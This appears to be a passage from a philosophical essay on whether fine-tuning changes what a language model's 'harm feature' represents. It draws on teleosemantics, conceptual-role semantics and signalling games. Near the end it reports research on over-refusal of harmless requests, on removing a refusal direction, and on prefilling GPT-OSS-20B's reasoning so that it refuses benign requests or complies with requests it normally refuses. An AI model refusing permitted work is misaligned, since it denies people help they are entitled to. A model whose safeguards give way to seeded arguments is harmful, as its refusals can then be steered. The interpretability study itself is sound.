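Suppose a researcher edits the model's weights, instead of training it, so that the harm feature triggers refusals. The edited weights happen to be exactly those that fine-tuning would have produced. The edited model and a fine-tuned one respond identically to every request, but only the fine-tuned model was rewarded for refusing.

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica, called Swampman, walks, talks and seems to recognize Davidson's friends, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it. On an etiological theory, its states have no functions at first and therefore no content, which many people find hard to believe. On an account like Shea's, Swampman could begin to acquire functions as soon as it survived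 or learned something because of its behaviour. *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses a similar "Swamp LLM".

The edited model is only partly like Swampman, because pretraining shaped its harm feature. On an etiological theory, the feature keeps its existing content and gains none from the new connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into simple steps for a robot. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so they hold that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states represent. But training a model further on robot control can give its states new functions.

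If this is right, the edited model and the fine-tuned one can have harm features with different contents, and researchers couldn't discover the difference from weights, activations or behaviour. They would need the training records. This is a serious drawback for a theory of content in interpretability, where researchers often study models whose training data they have never seen.

Theories of function that ignore history avoid this result. On the systemic theory, associated with the philosopher Robert Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. The edited connection therefore has the function of triggering refusals as soon as it exists. Critics object that the theory doesn't account properly for malfunction, because if a part's function is something it is disposed to do, it can't have a function it is unable to perform. According to the Stanford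 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders reply that malfunctioning means working in a statistically unusual way, and others reply that biology doesn't need the notion of malfunction.

The statistical reply works badly for the harm feature. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a false alarm about a frozen process occurs in all of them and isn't unusual. Comparing activations instead of copies doesn't help. In the earlier example, where 1% of requests were harmful, 4,950 of the feature's 5,850 activations were false alarms, so correct detections would be the unusual cases and would count as malfunctions.

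*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes human intentions as a better standard. If people design, deploy or use a system to do something, then doing it is the system's "deployment function", whatever its training rewarded. A component's function is what it does to contribute to that. The paper argues that a component can have such a function even if engineers don't know what it does, as is the case for most components of a network. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, if a company deploys a chatbot to withhold dangerous help, and the harm feature contributes by carrying information about harm, then carrying that information is its function.

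This proposal handles the edited model sensibly, since the researcher wrote the connection to produce refusals. It also suits researchers who want to know how well a model will do its present job. However, it makes the feature's content depend on facts outside the model and its training. Suppose one company uses a model as a cautious assistant and another uses an exact copy to write crime fiction. The harm feature could then have different functions in the two copies, even though they have the same weights and history. Someone who wants help poisoning a person has a third purpose, so the proposal needs a rule about whose purposes count.

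There is also a risk of circularity, as there was with the teacher's intentions in Dretske's learning period. This may be acceptable for a language model, since we could explain the model's contents by people's intentions and explain those intentions in some other way. But the model's states would then have content only because of the people around it, while Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that the states have content whether or not anyone interprets them.

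### The first few updates

Before the first fine-tuning update, triggering refusals can't be the harm feature's function, because no refusal has yet helped to preserve the connection that produces refusals, though it can be after thousands of updates. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that even brief fine-tuning can start new functions, which leaves open how brief it can be.

In reinforcement learning, the model first has to refuse without having been trained to, as some pretrained models occasionally do. A reward then strengthens whatever produced the refusal, including the feature's connection to refusal, so the connection is now there partly because of what it did. When developers instead fine-tune a model on written examples of refusals, the first update strengthens the connection because refusing would have matched the example, even though the model hasn't refused anything yet. If a function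 requires actual past effects, the connection gains one only after it has begun to make refusals more likely and a later update preserves it for doing so.

The share of a connection that each stage of training built can be a misleading measure of how much a feature's function changed. The shares are easy to calculate from a complete record, because a weight is the sum of its starting value and all its updates. Suppose the connection from the harm feature to refusal has a weight of 0.02 after pretraining, 0.05 after ten fine-tuning updates and 0.80 after a thousand. Fine-tuning then accounts for 60% of the weight after ten updates and 97.5% after a thousand. But a weight of 0.05 may be too weak to produce a single refusal, so the 60% could greatly exaggerate the new function. And if pretraining built a connection that fine-tuning left alone because it was already useful, fine-tuning's share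 is 0%, even though fine-tuning maintained the function.

A modern-history theorist can accept that there is no exact moment of change, since emus' ancestors didn't lose the function of flight on a particular day. This vagueness is more awkward for someone who monitors a model during training, because for some number of updates there would be no fact about whether the harm feature's activity on a pasted murder scene was a mistake.

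## If content is a matter of functional role, does every rewiring change it?

Functional-role theories base a feature's content on its present causes, effects and links to other states, whatever its history, so the question of how many updates a feature needs before it has a new function does not arise. If a researcher edits a model by hand and it ends up with the same weights as a fine-tuned model, the two models' harm features therefore have the same content.

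### What a role includes

Philosophers usually state the theory for words and thoughts, under the name "conceptual-role semantics". *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) defines an expression's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, and more generally as the way it interacts with other expressions between sensory input and behaviour. This role excludes some of the expression's effects, just as the culinary role of herring includes only causes and effects connected with human dining, and not herring's effects on penguins. Similarly, the harm feature's activity might slightly change how much electricity a computer uses, but that isn't part of its functional role.

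Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that a role includes the effects a state would have if the inputs or other states were different. So the harm feature has its role even while it is inactive. A role still differs from an etiological function. If someone blocks the path from the harm feature to refusal, triggering refusals may remain its function but is no longer part of its role.

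One reason to accept functional-role theory is that it explains how two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of someone who accepts that table salt dissolves but doubts that sodium chloride does. Both terms refer to the same substance, but this person draws different conclusions from them. The theory can also distinguish the harm feature from a refusal signal that copies it perfectly, because only the signal produces refusals directly.

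Block separates a weak form of the theory, on which a state needs some role to have any content, from a strong form, on which its role also determines which content it has. The weak form allows the harm feature to keep its content in the Rewired case. On the strong form, if the whole role counts, the feature's content changes by definition, because training has changed its effects, which are part of the role that constitutes its content.

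This verdict has some intuitive appeal. In a 1987 paper (partly reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*), the philosopher Gilbert Harman counts practical reasoning that leads to action as part of a concept's role. He holds that a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how it is involved in thoughts that affect action. A pretrained model's harm feature affects which words the model predicts, but may not lead the model to avoid anything. If fine-tuning makes the same feature trigger refusals, a follower of Harman could say that the feature has come closer to representing danger.

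### From small changes to complete ones

The main objection is that the theory finds changes of content everywhere. Applied to fine-tuning, the argument runs:

1. A feature's content is its whole functional role.
2. Two features have the same content only if their roles are exactly alike.
3. Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights, at least slightly.
4. So nearly every feature comes to have slightly different causes or effects, and any feature linked to these has a different role too.
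5. So no feature in the fine-tuned model has the same content as any feature in the original.

The third premise is reasonable when developers let fine-tuning adjust every weight, but some methods adjust only a few. The fourth step makes this exception less important, because most features are linked to others, at least indirectly.

Fodor and Lepore make the general argument in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*. They think anyone who identifies content with inferential role will find it hard to avoid including the whole role. The result is holism, the view that a state's content depends on its links to all the others. Two systems of belief that differ at all would then differ completely, and nobody would mean the same thing by a word from one moment to the next. Margolis and Laurence call this problem meaning instability.

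The second premise is strict, but some versions of the theory do require it. Block describes Hartry Field's definition, on which sentences A and B have the same role if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C

where P measures how strongly the thinker believes one sentence given another. A change in a single one of these probabilities is enough to make the roles different. In Block (1998), in *Holism*, two people differ only in that pain makes one of them say "damn" and the other "darn". If we define mental states by their complete roles, these people share no mental states. By the same reasoning, two chat models would share no contents if one began its refusals with "Sorry" and the other with "Unfortunately".

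If every rewiring changed content, it would be hard to describe what fine-tuning does. Researchers who find that a model complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning want to say that the model still represents harm but now responds to it differently. They can't say this if every role has changed, because then no representation has kept its content. Block raises the corresponding problem for people who change their minds. Suppose I accept that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later reject it. What I infer from the sentence has changed, so on this view its meaning has changed too, and what I reject isn't what I accepted.

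### Choosing which links count

One reply, called molecularism, is that only some of a state's links help determine its content. Block imagines two people, only one of whom infers "dangerous" from "tiger". We would probably say they disagree about tigers. If they differed over whether tigers are animals, we might suspect they meant different things by "tiger".

The harm feature's link to refusal seems more like the link from "tiger" to "dangerous". People can recognize that a request is harmful and grant it anyway, so refusing doesn't seem to be part of thinking that something is harmful. If only the links to injury, crime and victims determine the feature's content, that content stays the same in Rewired. But someone who agrees with Harman about danger would say that at least some links to action help determine content. The reply therefore blocks the general argument that every rewiring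 changes content, but it doesn't settle whether the content changes in Rewired.

Molecularists also need a way to choose the links. Traditionally, they choose the analytic ones, which hold because of meaning alone, as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates analytic truths from the rest, and Fodor and Lepore agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*, philosophers have in recent decades become more hopeful about drawing such a line. But it is hard to see what the line would be in a network, because a connection to "crime" and a connection to "refuse" are both just weights.

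Block replies that the absence of a principled line doesn't force us to count everything. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from others, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, similarly separates the claim that content depends on all of a state's relations from the claim that content is unstable. For example, an election result depends on every vote, but changing one vote rarely alters it. This is a good answer to the worry about tiny changes in weights. It helps less with Rewired, where training makes a large, deliberate change to one link.

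Paul Horwich proposes counting only the links that explain the others, an idea Block also mentions. This could work in a network. Suppose the harm feature activates a feature for injury, which in turn affects predictions about hospitals, police and lawsuits. The link to injury explains the rest, so it counts. If fine-tuning then makes the injury feature trigger refusals, the old link explains the new effect too, and the harm feature keeps its content. If fine-tuning connects the harm feature to refusal directly, no other link explains the new one, so it may itself count as basic. Researchers could at least investigate which had happened.

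Fodor and Lepore have a second argument against counting the whole role. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but its role may not depend only on theirs. Someone might think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking this of cows or brown things in general. In a model, features for two cleaning products might trigger a refusal together but not separately. Block answers that the role of a word can include what it does in combination with other words. The role of the whole then depends on the roles of its parts, but each part's role must then include every such combination, which makes it even more sensitive to training.

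### Similar instead of the same

Block prefers to compare contents by degree rather than classify them as "same" or "different". Suppose, for example, that we measure how strongly the harm feature affects four later features in the original model, after fine-tuning on unrelated material, and after the change in Rewired.

| Later feature | Original | Unrelated fine-tuning | Rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
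| Crime vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Legal consequences | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Victims' distress | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity to original | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.82 |

The unrelated fine-tuning changed every one of the feature's effects, so on the strict theory the feature has new content. The graded theory seems to give the right result, which is that the content hardly changed after this fine-tuning but changed noticeably in Rewired.

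However, the figure of 0.82 depends on which later features we list. If we added sixteen more that the harm feature affects with a strength of 0.8 both before and after fine-tuning, the similarity in Rewired would rise to 0.97. Fodor and Lepore object along these lines that any two things are similar in some respect, so a theory of similar content has to specify which respects matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also think that similarity presupposes sameness, because we can't say that two people make many of the same inferences unless we can already say when their inferences involve the same concepts. In the table, we treat the refusal feature as the same before and after fine-tuning, although its own role may have changed.

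Researchers can partly avoid the second objection in language models, because the inputs and outputs are tokens, and a token's identity doesn't depend on its meaning. For example, "Sorry" is the same token before and after fine-tuning. They can therefore compare which tokens activate the feature and which tokens it promotes without first matching the features in between. This comparison isn't circular, but it leaves out much of the feature's role inside the network.

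Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer Fodor and Lepore by distinguishing two kinds of instability in models that represent each word by a vector based on the words it occurs with. In absolute instability the vectors move, and in differential instability their distances from one another change. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. Rotating all the vectors together, for example, moves them but leaves every distance the same. We can compare a word's meaning in two models by listing its nearest neighbours in each, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

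To see how much these relations change, Grindrod and colleagues built small models and then added to the texts they were built from. One model began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only a few thousand different ones. In this model, the nearest neighbours of "know" include "understand", "see" and "think". They then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. They also built a larger model from Wikipedia and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Across their models, the stability of a word's relations was roughly proportional to how often and how consistently the word occurred.

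This suggests that a holistic system can be fairly stable in practice. On a differential view, the rotation of OLMo-3's moral subspace in fine-tuning wouldn't by itself change any contents if the model's other directions turned with it. But a feature's functional role is much broader than a word's neighbours in a body of text, and Grindrod and colleagues set aside models that developers have trained further on human feedback. Adding ordinary text spreads small changes across the vocabulary, whereas training a model to refuse concentrates changes on features connected with harm, which might alter even a feature that was often and consistently active before.

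### Separating role from reference

The third reply divides content into an internal role and an external reference, meaning what the state picks out in the world. Block defends this two-factor theory with a variation on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and pools contain a different chemical, XYZ. When Block's trousers catch fire, he thinks "Water puts out fires" and jumps into a swimming pool. His twin on Twin Earth has a thought with the same role and jumps too. The shared role explains why both jump, even though Block's thought is about water and his twin's is about XYZ.

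If we use a causal theory for the external factor, the four cases come out as follows:

| Case | Internal role | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired | Changes | Stays the same |
| Retuned | Changes | May change |
| New reader | Gains a link | Stays the same |
| Disconnected | Loses a link | Stays the same |

A researcher could then say that a rewired feature still refers to harm but has a different role in the model, which is close to what many interpretability researchers seem to want to say. The theory also allows for errors, which roles alone do not distinguish from successes. The harm feature's role includes both its activity on a request for a bomb and its activity on the question about a frozen process. The activity on the frozen process question is an error only if the feature refers to harmful requests.

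However, the reference column depends on which theory of reference we choose, since Millikan's theory could make the reference change in Rewired. So the two-factor theory doesn't settle the disagreement between causal and teleosemantic theories. It also still needs similarity or a restricted set of links to keep roles stable.

Fodor and Lepore ask what makes a sentence's role match its truth conditions, and whether a sentence could have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they regard them as two parts of meaning. Some odd combinations are possible in a network. For example, developers could train a model to answer harmful requests more eagerly than harmless ones. On a causal theory, its harm feature would still refer to harm, though its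 role would be the reverse of the one we expect.

Harman instead uses a single factor, a functional role that extends to things in the world. Block suspects that this restates the two-factor theory, since dividing the role at the skin gives an internal role and something like reference. A chat model's "skin" would presumably be its input and output text. On Harman's version, the role would extend past the text to the user and what the user does with the answer.

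### One elephant feature or two?

So far we have assumed that we can identify the same feature before and after fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers have debated an example in which this is difficult. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals using 50 attributes, such as size, greyness and furriness, each with its own direction. The elephant direction is a sum of these directions, weighted to match the attributes of elephants. One circuit, a group of connected parts that does a particular job, reads this sum and retrieves the idea that elephants are afraid of mice.

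Developers then fine-tune the model on the Scrabble scores of animals' names. The model acquires an attribute for high-scoring names, and a new circuit reads the old bundle plus this attribute. The training data contain nothing about what animals fear, so the old circuit still reads the old bundle. If all the attributes are perpendicular and have equal weight, the cosine similarity between the two bundles is √(50/51), or about 0.99.

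Someone might conclude that the model has only attribute features and no elephant feature. If it also had a direction for elephants that was separate from every fact about them, both circuits would read that direction, and we could call it the elephant feature. The researcher who devised the animals-and-attributes setting answered that there are two closely related but distinct features, and that a good interpretability tool should show both. The same problem can arise in an ordinary model if fine-tuning slightly shifts a single elephant direction to reduce interference from a newly learned feature. Old circuits might then read the old direction while new circuits read the shifted one. On this answer, whether we can interpret the difference matters little, as long as the tool detects how large it is.

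This is good advice for building tools, because a small difference between bundles can matter. Suppose the circuit that predicts crime stories reads three attributes: violence, illegality and intent to hurt. The refusal circuit reads those three and a fourth, that a user is asking for help. Each attribute is 0 or 1, and each circuit computes the sum of its attributes divided by the square root of how many it reads. A pasted murder scene that has only the first three attributes gives 3/√3, or 1.73, in the prediction circuit and 3/√4, or 1.5, in the refusal circuit. If both circuits respond only above 1.6, the model predicts a crime story and doesn't refuse. A researcher who treated the two bundles as one harm feature would expect a refusal.

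The answer leaves open how different two bundles must be to have different contents. A causal theorist could say that both elephant bundles represent elephants, since nearly the same inputs activate them. On a functional-role theory, they have quite different contents, because one feeds a circuit that leads to mice and the other feeds a circuit that leads to Scrabble. But if both circuits read exactly the same direction, there would be one feature with one broad role. A 1% difference in cosine would therefore turn one content into two, which is strange unless the theorist counts features by a looser standard than an exact match.

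Some interpretability researchers question the broader assumption that a network's computation consists entirely of features that each have a direction and a single meaning. Many properties have their own directions, but this is weak evidence that all of them do. If a direction's meaning depends on the circuit that uses it, "harm" could be the right label in one circuit and too broad in another, and there may be no answer to how many elephant features a model has unless a circuit is specified. A model may also have learned things about harm that are not encoded in any direction and exist only in how its circuits tend to respond. Fine-tuning could then change how the model deals with harm without giving any feature a new role.

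### When a feature gains a reader

If content is the whole role, the harm feature's content changes in New reader too, because the feature gains the separate refusal signal as a consumer, even though each old connection works as before. This conclusion is harder to accept here than in Rewired. When someone who knows about tigers learns that tigers are a protected species, we would ordinarily say that the person has learned something new about tigers but still has the same concept of a tiger.

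Whether the harm feature's role differs between New reader and Rewired depends on how abstractly we describe that role. Block discusses a computer that displays decimal numbers but calculates in binary. If we ignore the steps that translate between them, a decimal number and its binary equivalent have the same computational role. Similarly, the harm feature leads to refusals in both New reader and Rewired, so its role is the same in both if we ignore the refusal signal in the middle. A functional-role theorist who describes roles this way would give the feature the same content in both cases, while one who counts every intermediate state would not.

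Another option, suggested by Eric Lormand, is for holists to make meaning more stable by allowing each symbol to have several meanings. The harm feature might have one content for predicting text and another for refusing, so that New reader would add the second and leave the first unchanged. Margolis and Laurence object that multiple meanings are unstable for much the same reason as single ones. Fine-tuning that adds a reader will usually also change the older connections slightly, so the feature keeps its prediction content only if we already accept that similar roles are enough for the same content.

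## Does the feature now describe the request or tell the model to refuse?

If the harm feature has one content for predicting text and another for refusing, the two might also differ in kind. Pretraining might have given the feature a descriptive content, "this request is harmful", and fine-tuning might have given it an instruction, "refuse". Ward (2026) notes that philosophers' familiar examples, such as fly detectors and edge detectors, represent something about the environment, although neuroscientists regularly ascribe other kinds of content to brain states, including motor commands. An instruction can't be true or false, so if the feature's content is now an instruction, we need a different account of its mistakes.

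### Direction of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use the same written list of groceries as a shopping list or as an inventory of what they have bought. If a shopping list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag, whereas if an inventory doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The inventory has descriptive content (how things are), and the shopping list has directive content (what to do).

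According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the function of a descriptive sign's producer is to make the sign match the world, while the function of a directive sign's consumer is to make the world match the sign. For a signal inside an animal or a network, we can ask which of the two, producer or consumer, has the job of making the signal and the world match.

This changes which of the harm feature's activations count as failures. In the invented sample of 1,000 requests, the feature is active on 180 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses 209 of these 220 requests and 8 of the other 780.

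| Content of the feature | Activations that match | Activations that don't | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This request is harmful" | 180 | 40 | Earlier layers, which activated the feature |
| "Refuse" | 209 | 11 | Later layers, which didn't produce a refusal |

Only 11 activations occur without a refusal, so the model must refuse at least 29 of the 40 harmless requests. Suppose one of these is the question about the frozen process. If the feature describes the request, it has misrepresented the question. If it tells the model to refuse, the model did what the feature's content requires. A developer could still object that the instruction was unwise and that the earlier layers should not have produced it, but it would not be false.

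### Signals that describe and direct

Millikan argues that some representations have both directions of fit. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The vervet monkeys' eagle call is probably an example, since it means both "there is an eagle" and "look up". Likewise, a hen's food call to her chicks means both "there is food" and "come and eat it". The harm feature might also mean both "this request is harmful" and "refuse it".

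Millikan denies that such a signal is just a description joined to an instruction. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure instruction only by combining it with facts about how to carry it out. An animal that keeps the two separate therefore needs practical inference, such as reasoning from the location of food and its desire to eat to the decision to go there. The chick needs no such inference because it approaches directly on hearing the call. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, and expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later.

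In the Rewired case, the development would run the other way, if the feature was purely descriptive at first. The philosopher Marc Artiga doubts that Millikan's theory allows for purely descriptive representations. As Shea explains the argument, a description has content only if there is some range of behaviours it should prompt, so it also has the directive content "do one of these". The pretrained harm feature would then already direct the model to predict a police report, a court scene or a hospital visit. Shea replies that such a long disjunction isn't a plausible content, because it wouldn't explain why any particular behaviour succeeds. That seems right for the harm feature. A simpler explanation for its usefulness in all these predictions is that the text is about harm.

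The label "harmful" may combine description and direction. Millikan tentatively suggests that words such as "rude" describe a thing's tendency to produce a certain attitude in a community and also serve to produce that attitude in the hearer. If "harmful" is like "rude", then calling a request harmful also discourages people from helping with it. A researcher who labels a feature "harmful" may therefore unintentionally ascribe some directive content to it.

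### Shea's criteria

It is tempting to say that a state has descriptive content if inputs cause it and directive content if it causes outputs. But almost every feature in the middle of a network has both causes and effects. Shea asks instead what explains the system's success at its tasks. For a state R that carries information about a condition C:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation.
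- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of the explanation, in a way that doesn't depend on R's producing C.

Shea also requires the explanation to be "unmediated", meaning roughly that it appeals to C itself and not to something correlated with C. A directive state would be pointless if its condition already held, whereas a descriptive state is useful because its condition holds, or probably does.

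Suppose fine-tuning has given a model the task of withholding dangerous help. In Rewired, the harm feature contributes to this task because it is active when requests are harmful and produces refusals. It therefore meets both criteria and is a pushmi-pullyu representation.

In New reader, one vehicle can carry the descriptive content and another the directive content. Shea discusses a similar arrangement in the prefrontal cortex of animals trained to choose left or right based on either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. One brain state represents both colour and motion, and another represents which of them currently matters. Together they produce a third state that drives the choice. The third state correlates with facts about the stimulus, but Shea gives it only directive content, because the other two states already explain how the animal takes those facts into account. By the same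 reasoning, a separate refusal signal could be purely directive even if it correlated perfectly with harm.

A directive state can also acquire descriptive content. When the brain issues a command to raise an arm, the leg muscles tense before the arm moves, to keep the body balanced. This works only if the arm is about to rise, so Shea holds that the command also represents that the arm will rise. If a model's later layers used the refusal signal to prepare an offer of safer help, that signal would also represent that a refusal was coming, but it still wouldn't represent that the request was harmful.

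Learning can also change a representation in the opposite direction, from descriptive to directive. A rat that has repeatedly seen a light come on just before food arrives will later learn to do things that turn on the light. Shea takes this to suggest that the state representing "the light is on" has come to direct the rat to turn it on. The parallel with fine-tuning is imperfect because the rat's description and its goal concern the same condition. A harm feature that changed in this way would direct the model to make requests harmful. To mean "refuse", the feature needs directive content about something other than what it describes, as the hen's call has.

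### What would satisfy the instruction?

If the refusal signal is directive, it also needs a condition that would satisfy it. According to Papineau, a desire represents the effect it has the biological function of producing. The relevant effect is the desire's specific function. For example, thirst has the function of getting water into the body, and it has performed this function even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

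This suggests that the refusal signal's content is "decline". When we used Papineau's theory to find what the harm feature describes, treating declining as the end gave the feature no content, because declining achieves that end whatever the request is. An instruction to decline avoids this problem because the model can fail to decline.

However, a signal can have directive content without being a desire. Papineau sees no good reason to credit frogs with desires, because they use separate sensory channels to catch prey and avoid obstacles, and damage can affect one ability without affecting the other. A refusal signal with a single fixed response seems closer to the frog's prey-catching system than to thirst. This leaves open whether any such signal amounts to a value.

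### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced a simple model of communication in 1969, which others have used to study how descriptions and instructions differ. In its basic form, as described in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025), a sender observes one of two equally likely states and sends one of two messages. A receiver sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Both players get a point if the act suits the state. If they repeat whatever earned points in the past, they can learn to communicate perfectly without agreeing beforehand on what the messages mean.

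Franke's *Signal meaning* presents Lewis's account of what the messages then mean. A message's indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. When communication is perfect, each message carries one bit of information about the state and one bit about the act, so nothing in the game makes it a description rather than an instruction. Shea reports that Brian Skyrms, who developed the informational version of this approach, accepts that all signals have both kinds of content.

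We can treat the layers before the harm feature as the sender and the layers after it as the receiver. The feature carries about 0.44 bits about whether a request is harmful. To find how much it carries about refusal, we need to know what the model does:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 209 | 11 | 220 |
| Feature inactive | 8 | 772 | 780 |
| Total | 217 | 783 | 1,000 |

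Suppose that before fine-tuning the model was no more likely to refuse when the feature was active than when it was inactive. The feature then carried 0 bits about refusal. After fine-tuning, the model refuses 21.7% of requests, so the starting uncertainty about its response is 0.755 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.286 bits when the feature is active and 0.082 bits when it is inactive, so

I = 0.755 − (0.22 × 0.286 + 0.78 × 0.082) ≈ 0.63 bits

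The feature still carries 0.44 bits of information about whether the request is harmful. It now carries more than that about what the model will do, so we might conclude that it has become mainly an instruction.

But the feature could carry 0.63 bits about refusal without affecting it, for example if another feature that responds to the same requests causes all the refusals. *Signals that make a difference* objects to Skyrms's measure for this reason. It argues that signals can explain their own origin and stability only if they affect acts as well as carry information about them. Some experiments on harm detection already test for information and effect separately. For example, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a harmfulness direction to measure whether a model's activations distinguish harmful prompts, then adds or removes the same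 direction to test whether it changes refusals.

A signal that causes an act may still be purely descriptive. Suppose a gardener closes the greenhouse windows whenever the thermometer reads below 5 degrees. The reading causes the gardener to close the windows and predicts this almost perfectly, but it only describes the temperature. It leads to closed windows because the gardener wants to protect the plants. When a signal has a single consumer that always responds in the same way, a description predicts the act just as well as an instruction does.

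Comparing 0.63 with 0.44 is also misleading, because how much information the feature carries about the request depends on how we describe the request. The feature removes 83% of the uncertainty about refusal and 61% of the uncertainty about harm. But if we ask instead whether the request is "harmful or alarmingly worded", the feature carries 0.66 bits, which is also 83% of the uncertainty, so the difference that seemed to favour "refuse" disappears.

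### More receivers, or more than one response

Kevin Zollman separates descriptions from instructions by adding a second receiver. In Zollman's game, which Chen describes, the two receivers must always do different things, and the state determines which does what. For example, a lookout might have two companions. If an eagle comes, the first should scan the sky while the second gathers the young. If a snake comes, they should swap jobs.

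The lookout could call "eagle" to both companions and leave one to scan the sky and the other to gather the young. The call then carries one bit about the predator, but none about the act when we average over the two companions, because their acts differ. Alternatively, the lookout could call "scan the sky" to one companion and "gather the young" to the other. Each call then carries one bit about the act, but none about the predator unless we also know which companion received it. Zollman counts the calls as descriptions in the first arrangement and as instructions in the second. If the lookout had only one companion, the averages couldn't differ in this way.

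A single receiver can also show whether a message is a description or a command, if its response depends on something besides the message. Lewis's idea was that a listener simply complies with a command but has to work out what to do about a description. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, a 2007 paper by Simon Huttegger, builds this into a game where both players can choose whether to deliberate. Shea finds this unhelpful for simple systems, because it is hard to say which of their processing is automatic and which is deliberation.

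Chen's own game avoids the difficulty by letting the receiver observe part of the world that the sender can't see. A message works as an imperative if it alone determines the best act, and as an indicative if the receiver must also use its own observation. Chen admits that one could interpret all the messages in this game as descriptions. Even so, the game suggests asking whether a feature's effect changes with the model's task or its other goals.

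Suppose users send the same 1,000 requests again, but now ask the model to label each one for a safety filter. The model uses the harm feature to choose the labels and never refuses. Over all 2,000 requests, the feature still carries 0.44 bits about harm, but its information about refusal falls from 0.63 to 0.24 bits. We would expect this of a description that the model uses for two purposes. If the feature had produced refusals in the labelling task too, it would have looked more like an instruction.

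### The reply-inversion result

The reply-inversion task provides this sort of variation, because a model that recognizes harm should answer "Certainly" in the task but refuse in ordinary conversation. In the models where the result holds up, strengthening the harm direction produces whichever response suits a harmful request in that setting, just as the lookout's call of "eagle" has different effects on different companions. The refusal direction pushes the model towards negative words in both settings, as an instruction would. So the harm direction seems closer to a description of the request, and the refusal direction closer to an instruction.

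*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) partly supports the view that the refusal direction tells the model to refuse. The direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks, and removing it lowered the refusal rate for those requests from 68% to 20%. However, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with requests that it answered. If the direction simply meant "refuse", it should have been strong on the wrongly refused requests too. The model may have other ways of producing refusals, or the direction may be partly about harm.

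There is also some evidence that two separate decisions within a single model use the same state. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction for deciding to refuse with the direction for approving or disapproving, at the same token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10, well within the range expected of unrelated directions there. Yet the interchange test showed that both decisions depend partly on the moral subspace. This shared use makes the state easier to interpret as a description of the request than as an instruction to refuse it.

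The reply-inversion result counts against "refuse" as the harm direction's only content, but the direction could still have pushmi-pullyu content, both describing the request and instructing the model to refuse in ordinary conversation. Its content could even be a conditional instruction: "refuse if the user wants help, and answer 'Certainly' if the user asks about harm". Shea's reply to Artiga gives a reason to prefer the description, since the harmfulness of the request explains why both responses are appropriate. But Shea's criteria concern effects that explain a system's success at its tasks, and steering shows only which effects a direction can have.

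It is also unclear what the refusal direction instructs the model to do, since answering "No" isn't declining to answer. When asked about a task that didn't force a choice between "Certainly" and "No", Zhao and colleagues said the model might sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No". They leave open whether models represent declining at all, or only produce the words people use to decline. The direction's content could therefore be "decline" or merely "give a negative reply".

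Models also differ in how easily their refusals can be changed. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with arguments that a request was dangerous, the model refused all seven harmless requests tested. When the arguments were that a request was acceptable, it complied with six of ten requests that it had always refused (five of ten in a repetition). The model seems to weigh its description of a request before acting on it, although the arguments may have changed its assessment of harm as well as its response to that assessment. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding harmful content at the layer where the refusal signal is usually measured strengthened that signal, but removing harmful content there didn't reliably weaken it, so Llama's refusal seems to be already fixed by that layer.

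All these experiments used finished chat models, so they can't show whether any feature went from describing the request to telling the model to refuse. The harm direction may have been descriptive since pretraining, with fine-tuning adding a separate directive signal computed from it. In that case, the model has acquired an instruction to refuse, but no descriptive feature has become directive.

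## Which experiments would show that the content has changed?

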